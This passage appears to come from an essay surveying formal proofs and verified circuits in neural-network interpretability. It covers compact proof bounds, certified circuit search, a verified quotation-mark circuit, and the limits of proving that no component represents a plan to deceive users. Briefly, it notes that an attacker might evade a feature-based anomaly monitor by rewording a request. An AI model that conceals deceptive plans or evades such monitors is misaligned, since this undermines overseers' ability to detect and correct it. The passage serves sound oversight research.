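The averaging trick shows how understanding a network can tighten a proof's bound. Suppose one part of a network contributes −y to a score and another contributes y + z, where y is between 0 and 10 and z is between −1 and 1. The lowest possible total is −1. Bounding the parts separately gives −10 and −1, for a total of −11. Averaging the second part over z gives y, and moving that y into the first part cancels the −y, which leaves a bound of −1. Finding this step requires knowing that the second part depends mostly on y.

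*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since an accurate explanation allows a tighter bound and a simple one allows a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was usually tighter for transformers that fit the simplified description more closely.

The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern. Attention depends on a product of several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume in the proof that the errors combined in the worst way. The resulting bound was useless, even though the actual error was small. They suspect that there may be no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in larger networks.

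The researchers also knew the task in advance. Their proofs show how well each transformer meets a human-written specification, and the researchers say the proofs led to no fundamentally new insights.

### Circuits with formal guarantees

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier while searching for a circuit. Their method starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's for every input in a region around the chosen images. To compare the two, they join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a single shared input.

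They compared this with the usual method, which checks only sample images, on four image networks. The robustness column gives the share of sampled circuits that stayed within δ throughout the region:

| Images | Size of sampled circuit | Size of proved circuit | Robustness of sampled circuit | Time to find proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
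| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Airport taxiways | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits were always robust by construction. They were only slightly larger, so the main drawback was the extra time they took, since the usual method finished in less than a second. But the guarantee covers only small regions, and there may be many circuits whose output stays close to the network's.

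The circuits also depend on the images chosen. *Certified Circuits* (2026) introduces a method that repeats the search on random subsets of the dataset and leaves out components on which it can't decide reliably. The method guarantees that the circuit won't change if edits to the dataset stay within a set limit. This protects against a few unusual examples, but not against a dataset that lacks a whole type of input.

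Somani's work comes closest to a language model. The task is to predict whether a quotation should close with a single or a double quotation mark. In a transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2, Somani proved four properties of a circuit with only three connections, for 1,280 fixed prompts:

- It makes the same choice as a short reference program.
- Each connection is necessary for at least some prompts.
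- Changes that shouldn't matter to the task don't affect the choice.
- Small errors in the final activations don't affect it either.

The proofs took 67 seconds, but they apply to a modified circuit rather than one that training had produced. Somani had replaced several of the transformer's standard operations with ones that a solver can handle, and had replaced the circuit's attention heads with short programs. Attempts to verify circuits found in the trained network had failed. For the similar task of closing brackets, no circuit was exact unless it kept all 144 attention heads. Somani also found that the quotation circuit fails on a prompt outside the 1,280.

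Verifying a whole language model would require combining guarantees for its parts, much as a program verifier combines the contracts of procedures. Ladner and Althoff propose proving that every possible output of one block of layers lies within the region covered by the next block's proof. In their GPT-2 example, the covered region is still about five times too small. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that work on proofs and verified circuits is still limited to small models, and that a guarantee about a circuit's behavior doesn't make it the one true circuit.

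Training for verification could help. Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's autoencoder with a penalty on its worst-case error, which reduced the error they could certify by about 90 percent. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proven to stay in the top 20 when the wording changed.

### Specifications without an author

Assuming that common behavior is correct makes sense for `withdraw`, because a programmer wrote the procedure for a purpose and the bank tested it. Developers also intend a network as a whole to behave in certain ways, for example that a chatbot should refuse to help with a crime. But nobody decided what neuron 212 should do. Training gave it weights that improved the network's overall performance.

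A rule inferred for that neuron can therefore be accurate or inaccurate, but the neuron has no original purpose to violate, so it isn't a bug even if it responds to both French text and chess. An inferred rule describes what a component does, and a person has to decide whether the network should contain it.

People can still give a component a purpose. If a company uses a feature to detect dangerous requests, it is an error for the feature to stay inactive on one. Somani's programs have a purpose from the start, because someone specified their task before putting them into the network. In both cases, the specification comes from a person and not from the recorded activations.

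### Claims that no component ever does something

The strongest use people might hope for is proving that something is absent, for example that no component of a network ever represents a plan to deceive its user. Such a claim about all components requires more than Prophecy's proofs about digits, which concern an output that anyone can observe.

Specifying a component would first require a complete list of components. Ladner and Althoff warn that an autoencoder with too few features may never represent an unsafe feature, so nobody would observe it. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that even a very large catalog describes a network completely only under strong assumptions, including that the whole computation consists of interpretable features.

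A complete list might still not be enough. In the four-neuron network, a is active if at least one input is 1, b is active if both are, and c and d are each active for only one pair of input values. No neuron represents "exactly one input is 1" (XOR), yet the network computes it. Showing that no neuron computes XOR therefore doesn't rule out that the network does.

The claim must also hold for every input, including any that an attacker finds outside the corpus, and a proof would have to cover the connections between features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies connections that exist only because unrelated features overlap, and describes them as a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single examples to general claims about a model. No current method can overcome all of these difficulties for a language model.

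### Less demanding uses

An anomaly detector only needs rules that usually hold. If a combination of features never appeared in a million ordinary conversations, a person can review the first conversation where it does. Such a detector raises false alarms, as the monitor for handwritten digits did. The paraphrase results suggest that an attacker might also avoid a warning by rewording a request.

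Researchers can also use rules to form hypotheses. A researcher who learns that one feature is nearly always active before another can change the first and see whether the second responds. A false rule then leads to only one failed experiment. The two programmers who changed `replace` used Daikon's output in much the same way.

Developers could also compare two versions of a model by running both on the same inputs and listing the rules that hold for only one. The old version serves as the reference, so developers have to decide only whether each change is acceptable, not what each component is for. If the new version came from further training of the old one, its neurons probably still correspond to the old version's. A newly trained autoencoder might find different features even if the model had hardly changed, so it is safer to use the old autoencoder for both versions and check that it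 still reconstructs the new version's activations well.
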